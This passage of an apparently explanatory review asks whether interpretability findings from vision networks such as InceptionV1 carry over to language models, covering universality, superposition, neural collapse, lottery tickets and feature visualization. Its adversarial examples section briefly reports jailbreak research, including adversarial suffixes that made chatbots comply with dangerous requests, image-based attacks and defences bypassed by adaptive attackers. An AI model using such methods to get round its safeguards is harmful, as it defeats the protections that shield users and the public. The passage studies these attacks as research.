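In all four sizes, heads with a high score appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. Trott also compared how the highest score in each model rose over training, and found an average correlation of 0.99 between two seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher. The position of the heads varied much more than their timing. In the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and their relative depth was not very consistent across model sizes.

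Those correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that start low, rise once at about the same time and level off will correlate strongly. Trott also identified the heads only by where they attend and didn't test what they contribute to the model's predictions, so the experiment doesn't show that the heads do the same thing. The 36 models differ only in size and seed, so they are about the easiest case in which to find matching circuits. If position varies even among them, a claim that a circuit is in the same place in two unrelated networks needs its own evidence.

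InceptionV1 has no attention heads and does not take tokens as input, so a claim that it shares a circuit with a language model has to be based on function, geometry, or how features connect.

### Between vision models

One way to compare two networks is to join them. In *model stitching*, researchers take the first $k$ layers of network $f$ and the later layers of network $g$, and train only a simple map $h$ between them:

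$$F = g_m \circ \cdots \circ g_{k+1} \circ h \circ f_k \circ \cdots \circ f_1$$

If the stitched network $F$ still performs well, the later layers of $g$ can use what the early layers of $f$ produce. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) recounts a 2015 study by Lenc and Vedaldi that stitched a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on photographs of places, with little loss of performance. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones, which agrees with the anecdotal evidence for universality, since that also came from early layers. But stitching shows only that a simple conversion makes one network's output usable by the other, not that $f$ and $g$ compute the shared information in the same way.

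In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues get closer to comparing circuits by asking how much computation two large vision models share when both label a photograph "rabbit". They use a method related to the sparse autoencoder to learn one dictionary of features across the layers of both models, then prune each model's features to the ones it needs for a given class. For each pair of models, a few hundred features found in both pruned circuits were enough to produce 89 to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy. They also transferred a class from one model to the other without further training the second model. This is stronger evidence than the overlap, because the shared features still worked under an intervention.

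Hundreds of other features existed in both models, but only one model's circuit used them. Two networks can therefore share a feature but rely on it to different degrees. The percentages compare the shared part with the circuits that the tool extracted, so a computation that the tool missed in both models doesn't lower them. Fitting a single dictionary to both models may also make them look more alike than fitting two separate dictionaries would. Both models in each pair are large vision models, so the study doesn't test whether features and circuits carry over from a network the size of InceptionV1 to a larger one.

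### Between language models

Individual neurons match poorly even between language models that differ only in their random seed. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five seeds and found that only 1 to 5% of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs as a counterpart in the other models. The models may have learned different features, or they may have learned the same features and, because of superposition, spread them over their neurons differently.

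Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, provide evidence for the second explanation. They compared a 160-million-parameter Pythia transformer with a Mamba model of similar size. Mamba has no attention. It reads text while updating a running summary, called its state, at every token. Wang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models and recorded each feature's activity over a million tokens. For each Pythia feature $i$, with activity $v_i$, they looked for the best partner among all the Mamba features $u_j$:

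$$\rho_i = \max_j\ \mathrm{corr}(v_i,\ u_j)$$

With nearly 600,000 candidates, some will correlate well by luck, so the researchers repeated the search with equally sparse random features. They also made two comparisons between more similar systems to show how high the score could reasonably go.

| What they compared | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
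| Two Pythia models from different seeds | 0.725 |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.681 |
| Pythia and random features | Almost always below 0.2 |

Training a second set of autoencoders on the same model lowers the score from a perfect 1 to 0.806. Changing the seed lowers it by another 0.08, and changing the architecture from a transformer to Mamba lowers it by only 0.04 more. Retraining the autoencoders therefore accounts for more of the disagreement than changing the architecture does. When Wang and colleagues matched neurons instead of features, the average score was only 0.291.

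However, both models learned from the same text, split into the same tokens. The pairs with correlations near 1 mostly fire on something simple, such as one word, a prefix or a punctuation mark, which two models with the same tokens would almost inevitably learn. Features with more complex meanings matched less well. Some of these pairs responded to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it, so a low correlation doesn't prove that a feature has no counterpart.

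Wang and colleagues also looked for an induction circuit in Mamba. They replaced some of the model's internal values with those from an altered text and checked whether it still completed the repeated pair. The information passed mainly through one layer's state. In Mamba, a short convolution gathers both tokens of the pair and writes them into the state one position late, whereas a transformer uses two attention heads. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two architectures run the same algorithm. The circuits are similar in function and general structure, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure the similarity numerically.

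*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) measures how much circuits overlap between models. Its overlap score is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either. For modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock), the overlap was 0.82 between a smaller and a larger Llama model and 0.68 between GPT-2 and Llama. For factual questions, the figures were 0.74 and 0.49. Circuits overlapped more within a model family than across families, and the gap was larger for factual questions, the less mechanical task. The study matches connections by checking whether the features at their ends have correlated activations, so it can mistake different features that often occur together, such as fur and dog, for the same feature.

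Different models may not share a circuit even for a mechanical task. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked six open models questions such as whether 1923 is greater than 1987. Each model answered correctly at least 98% of the time. The researchers looked for the components responsible using *activation patching*. They ran each model on a question and on the same question with the numbers swapped, copied one component's activations from the first run into the second, and measured how far the second answer moved towards the first.

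In four of Alibaba's Qwen models, one or two attention heads about two-thirds of the way through the network had the largest effect. Activations for "yes" and "no" questions were mixed together before the layer with these heads and formed separate groups after it. The groups had already begun to separate two layers before the most influential head in Meta's Llama 3 and several layers before it in Google's Gemma 2, so in these models that head was passing on a signal that other components had produced. Bhardia and colleagues found no small set of heads that produced this signal.

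Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the circuit doesn't generalise across families. But Llama 3 and Gemma 2 were also the two largest models and the only two labelled as instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers had trained them further to follow requests, so the difference could come from family, size or instruction tuning. Their claim that no head in Llama or Gemma stands out sharply is weaker than the rest of their argument, because Llama's top head scored 0.23 and the runner-up 0.09, a wider gap than the 0.22 and 0.13 in the largest Qwen model. The earlier separation is better evidence of a difference.

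This study also shows why similar representations need not mean similar circuits. All six models end up with activations that distinguish "yes" from "no", but the Qwen models appear to produce this signal in one or two heads, while the others build it up earlier and more diffusely. Someone who compared only the later layers could easily infer a common mechanism. The same difference between representation and mechanism affects the best-known comparison of vision with language.

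### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. They named the hypothesis after Plato's cave, comparing pictures and sentences to the shadows that the cave's prisoners see instead of real things.

Their main evidence is a score based on neighbours. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, and gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each picture $i$, they found the ten other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly, $S_{\text{img}}(i)$. For its caption, they found the ten captions that the language model represents most similarly, $S_{\text{txt}}(i)$. The score is the average overlap between the two lists:

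$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_{\text{img}}(i)\cap S_{\text{txt}}(i)|}{k}, \qquad n = 1024,\ k = 10$$

If a photograph of a lighthouse has three of the same neighbours in both lists, it contributes 0.3. Huh and colleagues computed the score for every pair of layers, one from each model, and kept the highest.

Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores, as did more capable vision models. The highest score was 0.16, so on average fewer than two neighbours in ten agreed. The expected score for unrelated models at any one pair of layers is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01, so the agreement is far above chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

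The result also depends on how they represented a caption. They found strong alignment when they averaged the language model's vectors over all the caption's tokens, but not when they used only the last token's vector. A language model predicts the next word from that last vector, so the score shows that the information is somewhere in the caption's vectors, but not that the model combines it to make its prediction.

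Why should pictures and text lead to the same place? Huh and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Events happen in this world, and each event produces exactly one picture and exactly one description, with no information lost in either. Now take a network that learns to tell which observations tend to occur close together in time. Under suitable conditions, its measure of similarity between observations $a$ and $b$ settles, up to a constant, at

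$$K(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

This quantity is high when two observations occur together more often than they would by chance. Events co-occur equally often whether a camera or a writer records them, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on descriptions learn the same $K$.

In a small example with real data, Huh and colleagues counted how often colours appear near each other in photographs and used the counts to arrange the colours in space. They made another arrangement from language models' vectors for phrases such as "the color red". Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive colours, although the language models were trained only on text.

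Huh and colleagues accept that models can't converge on information that only one of them receives. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and some ideas, such as a belief in the freedom of speech, can't be shown in a photograph. More detailed captions gave higher alignment scores, which is consistent with this limit.

### Later tests of the hypothesis

The similarity score between two models can rise with their size even if they have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Some measures have a higher chance level when the vectors have more dimensions, as they do in larger models. Larger models also have more layers, so a search for the best-matching pair of layers is more likely to find a high score by chance.

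Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, repeat the whole analysis many times, including the search over layers, and record the score $\tau$ that shuffled data rarely exceed. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

which is zero for anything that chance could easily produce and one for a perfect match.

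The correction barely affected the neighbour score, whose correlation with language ability stayed near 0.85. But the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, a popular measure that compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the wider geometry. They also found no agreement on the distances between neighbours. They write that the trend in global measures "largely disappears", though a correlation of 0.45 is still evidence of a trend, if weaker than before.

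*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it links all the inputs into one connected network with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links two models share. This overlap also survived the correction and generally grew with model size. When the lengths of the shared links had to agree as well, alignment weakened and its growth with model size flattened, both locally and globally.

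They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, across the whole set, but much less on how far apart those inputs are. The claim about distances is well supported and agrees with Gröger and colleagues. The claim about which inputs are related is less secure, because the global measure behind it is partly local. It uses the shortest network connecting all the inputs, which includes every input's link to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of the network's links. Some of the global agreement may therefore be the familiar local agreement measured another way.

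*Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) found similarly high alignment scores for correct picture-caption pairs and for near misses, in which the caption fits the general scene but has some details wrong. These measures therefore pick up the broad subject of a picture and miss finer distinctions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that newer language models still follow the trend if the captions are clean and informative. Alignment between separately trained vision and language models could exceed that of models trained to match pictures with text, but it stayed well below the alignment between two vision models or two language models.

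*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) claims that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. A rotation preserves distances, so this would be a closer match than the other tests found. The paper compares the models through their Jacobians, which describe how a network's output responds to small changes, so its result need not contradict theirs.

Models that answer questions about pictures provide a different kind of evidence. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) kept pretrained vision encoders and language models frozen and trained only a small network to convert the encoder's output into the language model's input. At each layer of the language model, they compared the converted image patches with the vectors that the same model produces for words in about three million captions. According to an AI judge, checked against human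 ratings, the nearest words described the patch or its picture in 68% of cases, averaged over 15 models.

The method worked even with an encoder that had learned from images alone, although the resulting models wrote worse captions. This supports the idea that a simple translation can connect vision to language. But Krojer and colleagues trained the converter on captioned pictures to produce output the language model could use. Its success therefore shows that the two networks are compatible after translation, but not that they had the same features beforehand, let alone that they compute them with the same circuits.

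### Mouse brains

Olah and colleagues suggested that it would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality if neuroscientists found a feature in a brain that had first been discovered in an artificial network. Curve detectors could not provide this evidence because biologists already believed that brains have them. Some neuroscientists had proposed high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

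Mice have neurons similar to the high-low frequency detectors found in artificial vision networks. In *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2023), Ding, Tran and colleagues trained an artificial network to predict how individual neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to images. They used it to design varied images that should all excite the same neuron, and confirmed the effect in living mice. Some neurons responded to a fixed pattern in one part of their visual field and to a texture in the other, however the texture was shifted. In natural images that excited these neurons, the border between the two parts tended to fall on the boundary of an object, where fine detail met coarser detail.

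The mouse neurons seem to do much the same job as those in InceptionV1, but the match isn't exact. Ding and colleagues identified the neurons by their tolerance for shifted textures and found the difference in detail in later analysis. They compared responses, not wiring, so the finding supports a shared function but doesn't show whether the circuits match. Still, a mouse and an image classifier differ far more in construction than any two artificial networks do, and they share a visual world in which objects have edges and backgrounds blur. The result therefore strengthens the case that natural images lead very different systems to similar early features, but it doesn't strengthen the case for such features in a text-only model.

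### From a small classifier to a language model

Both Huh and colleagues and Gröger and colleagues compared language models with vision transformers, not small convolutional networks like InceptionV1. Even if their results are right, the reasons Huh and colleagues give for convergence suggest that InceptionV1 should show less of it. They argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, and that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation available. InceptionV1 is small and has a single task. They also restrict their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, because a specialised system may do better with shortcuts.

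Two of their results support this. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve a wide range of visual tasks represented images similarly, while the weaker ones differed from the rest and from each other. CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on images and captions, became less aligned with language models after further training to classify ImageNet photographs, so training like InceptionV1's may reduce the similarity that the hypothesis predicts.

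The best-supported similarity between small vision classifiers and language models is therefore a loose one. Capable vision models and language models partly match in which things they represent as similar, and a small classifier may share some of this structure for the objects it was trained to recognise. For example, if InceptionV1 represents huskies as more like wolves than like teapots, a language model probably does too, though most people would expect this without looking inside either network. The evidence that the models match in how far apart they represent things is much weaker. None of these studies matched an individual feature of a small image classifier with one in a text-only model, or found a circuit common to both.

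These scores also can't settle claims about how networks store information in general. An input's nearest neighbours could all differ between two networks that both use superposition, or all match when only one of the networks uses it. Evidence for such claims has to come from looking for the same phenomenon inside language models.

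## Four findings from vision networks tested in language models

Researchers have looked in language models for four phenomena first studied in vision networks: superposition (how a network stores information), adversarial examples (how it fails), neural collapse (the geometry that training produces) and lottery tickets (which weights training needs). These cases were chosen for their variety, so nobody could compute a success rate from them, but they show what helps a finding carry over and what stops it.

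### Superposition

The original observation came from InceptionV1's car circuit, in which the car feature passes from a dedicated neuron to a group of dog detectors. Olah and colleagues took this as a sign that mixing features in the same neurons is useful rather than accidental, because the network already had a clean car neuron. But this was an interpretation of a single circuit.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce superposition in networks small enough to understand completely. The input is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to restore it:

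$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the smaller space, $b$ is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared errors, with more weight on features marked as important.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on sparsity. When every feature was always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

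In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others are 144 degrees apart, so the cosines between them are 0.31 and −0.81. If each direction has length 1.20 and each constant is −0.45, the network produces these outputs.

| Features present, at strength 1 | Output for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

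The output reproduces a feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When features 1 and 3 occur together, the output shows neither of them and instead shows feature 2, which is absent from the input. If each feature is present in 20% of inputs, two or more occur together in 26% of inputs. If each is present in 10%, that falls to 8%. Sparser features therefore cause fewer errors, and once they are sparse enough, the benefit of storing extra features outweighs the errors.

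In a larger version with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features formed small groups shaped like triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these neat shapes were partly a quirk of the toy model, and thought it very unclear what would generalise to real networks.

They did have a reason to expect superposition itself in language models, because text, like images, has many properties worth representing, most of them rare. Neurons with one clear meaning also seem much rarer in large language models than in InceptionV1, as we would expect if language models had more superposition. But text may not be the only cause, because *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes vision transformers as more polysemantic than convolutional networks.

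Some of the most direct evidence for superposition in language models comes from compound words. A model receives "social security" as two tokens, but the phrase means something that neither word means alone. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) tested 21 such compounds on Pythia models. In the early layers of a one-billion-parameter model, it found many neurons that fire for a compound but not for other pairs containing one of its words. According to a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, these neurons also respond to unrelated phrases, yet the sum of three of them picked out one compound almost perfectly. Superposition would produce this pattern, because it lets neurons that are individually ambiguous identify a feature together. But the 2023 study didn't show that the layer holds more features than neurons, and each neuron might be responding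 to some finer property that the phrases share.

The same study found neurons that detect French text. Deleting one raised prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Even within one family of language models, it is hard to infer a neuron's importance in a large model from its importance in a small one.

Other evidence is less direct. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than the model has dimensions. But researchers choose the size of the autoencoder's dictionary, so the count alone is weak evidence. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses superposition to explain why prediction error falls so steadily as models grow. Random directions in $m$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, so doubling the width halves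 the interference. This explanation fits the steady fall in error, but other theories also predict it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, not an established fact. One reason is that polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Suppose two neurons store two features along the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions are perpendicular and there are enough neurons for both features. Barez and colleagues also point out that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features where there is no superposition.

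Newer work has also changed the geometry researchers expect to find. Most of the toy experiments used independent features, but real features are correlated. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that overlap between correlated features can help, because the presence of one is evidence for the other. If "snow" and "skiing" often occur together, pointing them in similar directions makes both easier to recover. Networks trained on such data form clusters and rings like those found in language models, so pentagons are the wrong shape to look for in a language model.

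Elhage and colleagues predicted from the toy model that mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their parts on each token, would have less superposition. Kimi K2 and many other large models now have this design, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of the prediction.

The broad claim has held up because its cause is present in both images and text: there are many rare features and few dimensions to represent them. The detailed geometry depends on which features occur together, so it has to be worked out separately for text. Even if the broad claim is right, a method that worked on InceptionV1 may work less well on a language model. Researchers read the curve circuit directly from InceptionV1's weights, but overlapping features also create weights that serve no purpose in the computation. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes these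 weights as a central obstacle to understanding a language model's circuits as a whole rather than one example at a time.

### Adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong label. Inputs altered this way are called adversarial examples. The most famous one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). InceptionV1 correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence, but after an invisible change to the image, it chose "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

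Many of the altered images from 2013 also fooled classifiers that had a different design or were trained on different photographs, an early sign that the weakness was not specific to one network. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that it comes from many small changes adding up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and a network computes weighted sums of them. A tiny change to each number can change a sum a lot if all the changes push it in the same direction. Any network with many inputs and mostly linear operations should then have the weakness, even if its inputs are not photographs.

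The claim has to be restated for text, because a token can't be changed by an invisibly small amount. The nearest equivalent is a change that should not affect the model's response but does. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a distracting sentence to passages without changing the correct answers to questions about them. The average score of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%.

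In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues found strings of mostly meaningless text that led open chatbots to comply with dangerous requests they had been trained to refuse. The strings also worked on some closed models, whose weights the researchers had never seen, though success rates ranged from about 2% on one model to more than 80% on another. Altered images had similarly fooled several classifiers at once.

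The weakness seems to persist in language models but to be harder to find because text is discrete. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that the automated text attacks of the time were unreliable against chatbots, but that models that also accept images were easy to mislead through the image. Image input is continuous, as it was for InceptionV1.

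Defences have improved but not solved the problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve recent defences against attackers who adapted to them. Most failed more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most had found almost no successful attacks. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that doing so now took its experts hours instead of minutes for some systems. Many such "jailbreaks" are elaborate persuasion, not small changes to an input, so counting them all as adversarial examples overstates the similarity to vision.

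Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that classifiers rely on patterns that people can't see but that do predict the label. Others blame superposition. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Stevinson and co-workers on small networks. In networks with fewer dimensions than classes, the class directions overlapped and attacks exploited the overlap. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, the directions became perpendicular and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

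That is good evidence for the small networks. The evidence for larger networks is indirect, and studies have found conflicting results on whether networks trained to resist attacks represent more or fewer features. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how common this cause is in deep networks.

The weakness carried over despite large changes in design and training, which is reason enough to expect it in the next language model. But there is no agreed explanation for it, so a defence built on one theory of why image classifiers fail may not address the cause of a chatbot's failures.

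### Neural collapse

A classifier can keep changing long after it stops making mistakes on its training images. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late phase in three network designs on seven image datasets, including ImageNet. They trained 480 models at various learning rates, each for 300 or 350 passes through the data, and measured the best one for each of the 21 combinations of design and dataset.

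In the last layer before the labels, the vectors for all the images of one class converged towards a single point, the class average. The class averages moved to equal distances from their common centre, with the same angle between every pair. The weights for each label lined up with that label's class average, and the network came to choose the label whose average was nearest to the image's vector. Papyan and colleagues call these four changes *neural collapse*.

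For $C$ classes, the angle $\theta$ between any two averages, seen from the centre, satisfies

$$\cos\theta = -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

which is the widest angle that all pairs can have at once. Three classes form a triangle with angles of 120 degrees at the centre, and four form a tetrahedron. With 1,000 classes the angles are barely more than 90 degrees. The arrangement needs at least $C-1$ dimensions, so the 1,024 numbers in InceptionV1's last layer would just be enough for its 1,000 categories.

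A language model is also a classifier, with each token in its vocabulary as a class. Researchers had linked neural collapse in image networks to better performance on new data, which gave them a reason to look for it in language models. But Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, point out that language models violate all four conditions under which it normally appears.

| Condition | What happens in text |
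|---|---|
| At most one more class than dimensions | GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 dimensions |
| Equally many examples of each class | In one set of children's stories, tokens average 16,000 examples, with a standard deviation above 32,000 |
| Similar inputs have the same label | In those stories, a comma follows an opening "Once upon a time" only three-quarters of the time |
| Training continues to near-zero error | Most models see their data only a few times |

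Wu and Papyan trained 230 language models on these stories, with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters. The larger and longer-trained models came closer to having some of the properties. By the paper's measure, the vectors within a class varied less, and the nearest class average matched the model's own choice more often. There were too many classes for equal angles, but the averages spread more evenly in all directions. The label weights did not line up with the class averages.

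They also trained 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data. Models with more evenly spread averages tended to predict new text better, and evenness accounted for about 49% of the variation in error. So, in at least one small design, model size alone does not explain the link between evenness and performance.

The finding about variation within classes is less secure. Wu and Papyan divided the variance by the fourth power of the distance between class averages, rather than the usual square. Making every vector in a model ten times longer would leave the geometry unchanged but reduce their measure a hundredfold. The class averages did get longer in wider models, which may explain some of the apparent collapse. Abrahao (2026) reports in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that the same variant produced a false trend with model size in an earlier version of that work.

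Abrahao instead measured the share of total variance between contexts that lead to the same next token. Complete collapse would make this share zero. In 13 of 14 models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, it was between 79% and 91%, with no consistent trend by size. The exception was GPT-2 XL, at 69%, whose averages lie unusually close to a single line.

The timing also differed. In the Pythia models, broad categories of tokens separated within the first thousand training steps. The separation then shrank, and in four of six model sizes it partly recovered. Image classifiers instead become steadily more regular at the end of training.

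The variance has to stay because contexts with the same next word can differ in which other words are likely. For example, "time" can follow both "once upon a" and "we ran out of". Almost nothing else is possible after the first phrase, but the second might also be followed by "money" or "milk". If the model gave both contexts the same vector, it would have to predict the same probabilities. Abrahao proves a version of this for categories of two tokens, where the variation must be at least proportional to the information that the context provides about which token comes next. For larger categories, the result is a conjecture.

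Full neural collapse fails in language models because of the prediction task, not because the data are words. Ambiguous labels on photographs could keep an image classifier's vectors apart for the same reason. Collapse would be more plausible in a language model fine-tuned to sort reviews into good and bad, which comes much closer to meeting the conditions. Someone comparing the networks stage by stage could have predicted this, since the conditions for the original result were known and are easy to check.

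### Lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked whether a large network needs all its weights to learn. They trained a network on small images of digits and objects, deleted a fraction of the smallest weights, reset the rest to their values from before training, and trained again. Many rounds of this produced subnetworks with less than 10 to 20% of the original weights that learned at least as fast and as well as the full network. The same subnetworks did worse with new random starting values. Frankle and Carbin compared each successful combination of connections and starting values to a winning lottery ticket.

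The method failed on bigger image networks. In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues reported that it worked on ImageNet if they reset the weights to their values from between 0.1% and 7% of the way through training, instead of to their starting values. They could then delete 80% of the weights of ResNet-50, a network with about 25 million parameters, without losing accuracy. Their later work suggested that this is because chance differences, such as the order of the images, can send a large network towards quite different solutions at the very start of training, but no longer do so after a short period.

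The procedure isn't specific to images, and language models also have many more weights than they seem to need, so the finding could plausibly carry over. *Playing the lottery with rewards and multiple languages* (2019) applied the method, with late resetting, to transformers that translate text. Subnetworks a third of the original size did almost as well as the full networks. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020) then studied BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters. On a range of tasks, 40 to 90% of the weights were unnecessary for fine-tuning. The remaining weights started from their pretrained values, though, so most of the learning had already happened.

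| Network and data | Weights reset to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks, small images | Starting values | Works |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Starting values | Fails |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Values from early in training | Works with 20% of the weights |
| Transformers, translation | Values from early in training | Nearly works with a third of the weights |
| BERT, fine-tuning | Pretrained values | Works with 10 to 60%, depending on the task |

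These results help separate failures caused by scale from failures caused by the kind of data. The original method failed when researchers moved from small images to ImageNet, so the difference between images and text can't have caused that failure. The same remedy then worked when they moved from images to text. If someone had gone directly from small image networks to a translation model and seen the method fail, they might well have blamed language. A researcher who finds that a result from InceptionV1 fails in a frontier model faces the same ambiguity, and can reduce it by also testing a large vision network and a small language model.

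Nobody knows whether frontier models contain winning tickets in the original sense, partly because looking for them is so expensive. If each round deletes a fifth of the remaining weights, getting down to 10% of the original weights takes eleven rounds, each with its own training run. Few organisations could afford even one extra run at that scale.

Experiments that need less compute answer different questions. *SparseGPT* (2023) removed at least half the weights of trained models with about 175 billion parameters, with little loss in quality. This shows that a trained model doesn't need all its weights, but not that the smaller network could have been trained on its own. Another group found that reinforcement learning substantially changes only 5 to 30% of a language model's weights. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) argues that random sparse subnetworks are enough for reinforcement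 learning on problems with checkable answers. If almost any subnetwork will do, small subnetworks are still sufficient, as in the image experiments, but none is a special "winning ticket", and the original claim that particular connections and starting values matter does not hold for this stage of training.

### From language models back to vision

Findings can also carry over from language models to vision networks. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reported that many attention heads in language models put much of their attention on the first token, regardless of its meaning. At about the same time, *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) described a small share of image patches, mostly in plain backgrounds, whose vectors were about ten times as long as the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) connected the two by finding extreme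 values at a few tokens in language models and then similar ones in vision transformers. A likely common cause is that a head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head must put its attention somewhere even when nothing is useful to attend to. In support of this, researchers at Alibaba found in 2025 that adding a gate that can shut off a head's output cut the average attention on the first token from about 47% to 5%. The long vectors in vision transformers also seem to store information about the whole image, so they may not serve the same function as their counterparts in language models. Still, a language model is a better guide to this phenomenon in vision transformers than InceptionV1 is, because InceptionV1 works on the same photographs but has no attention heads and so cannot have attention sinks.

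## Interpretability methods carried between vision and language

Interpretability methods carry over from vision to language more easily than findings do. Most methods need only a network's activations and gradients, and a language model has both. A gradient lists how much one number, such as a score, would change for a tiny change in each number it depends on. A program written for InceptionV1 can often run on a frontier model with modest changes. But the fact that it runs is little evidence that its output explains the model, because a heat-map program will produce a heat map for any network, including one with random weights.

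An interpretability method that passed its tests on images has to be tested again on text, because it may have worked for reasons specific to images. The test has to be an experiment on the target model that would come out differently if the method's answers were false. Researchers can randomise the model's weights and check that the answer changes. They can also use the answer to predict the effect of an intervention, such as deleting a feature, and then intervene to check the prediction.

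### Feature visualization

Feature visualization, which supplied some of the evidence for curve detectors, searches for the image that excites a unit most:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \big[a(x) - R(x)\big]$$

Here $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on image $x$, and $R(x)$ penalizes noisy, unnatural images. The program starts from random pixels and computes the gradient of the activation with respect to each one. It then changes each pixel's value slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats.

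People learn less about what excites a unit from optimised images than from real photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked participants which of two photographs would excite a unit of InceptionV1 more. Participants were right 82% of the time after seeing images optimised to excite the unit, and 92% of the time after seeing real photographs that excite it. Guessing would give 50%.

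Several of the same researchers tested a possible defence of the technique, that optimised images show what causes an activation while photographs may show only what tends to accompany it. They asked people which of two patches of a photograph changed the activation more when covered. People were right 60% of the time with no help, 68% with optimised images, and 66 to 67% with alternatives such as photographs, so optimised images had little advantage over the alternatives.

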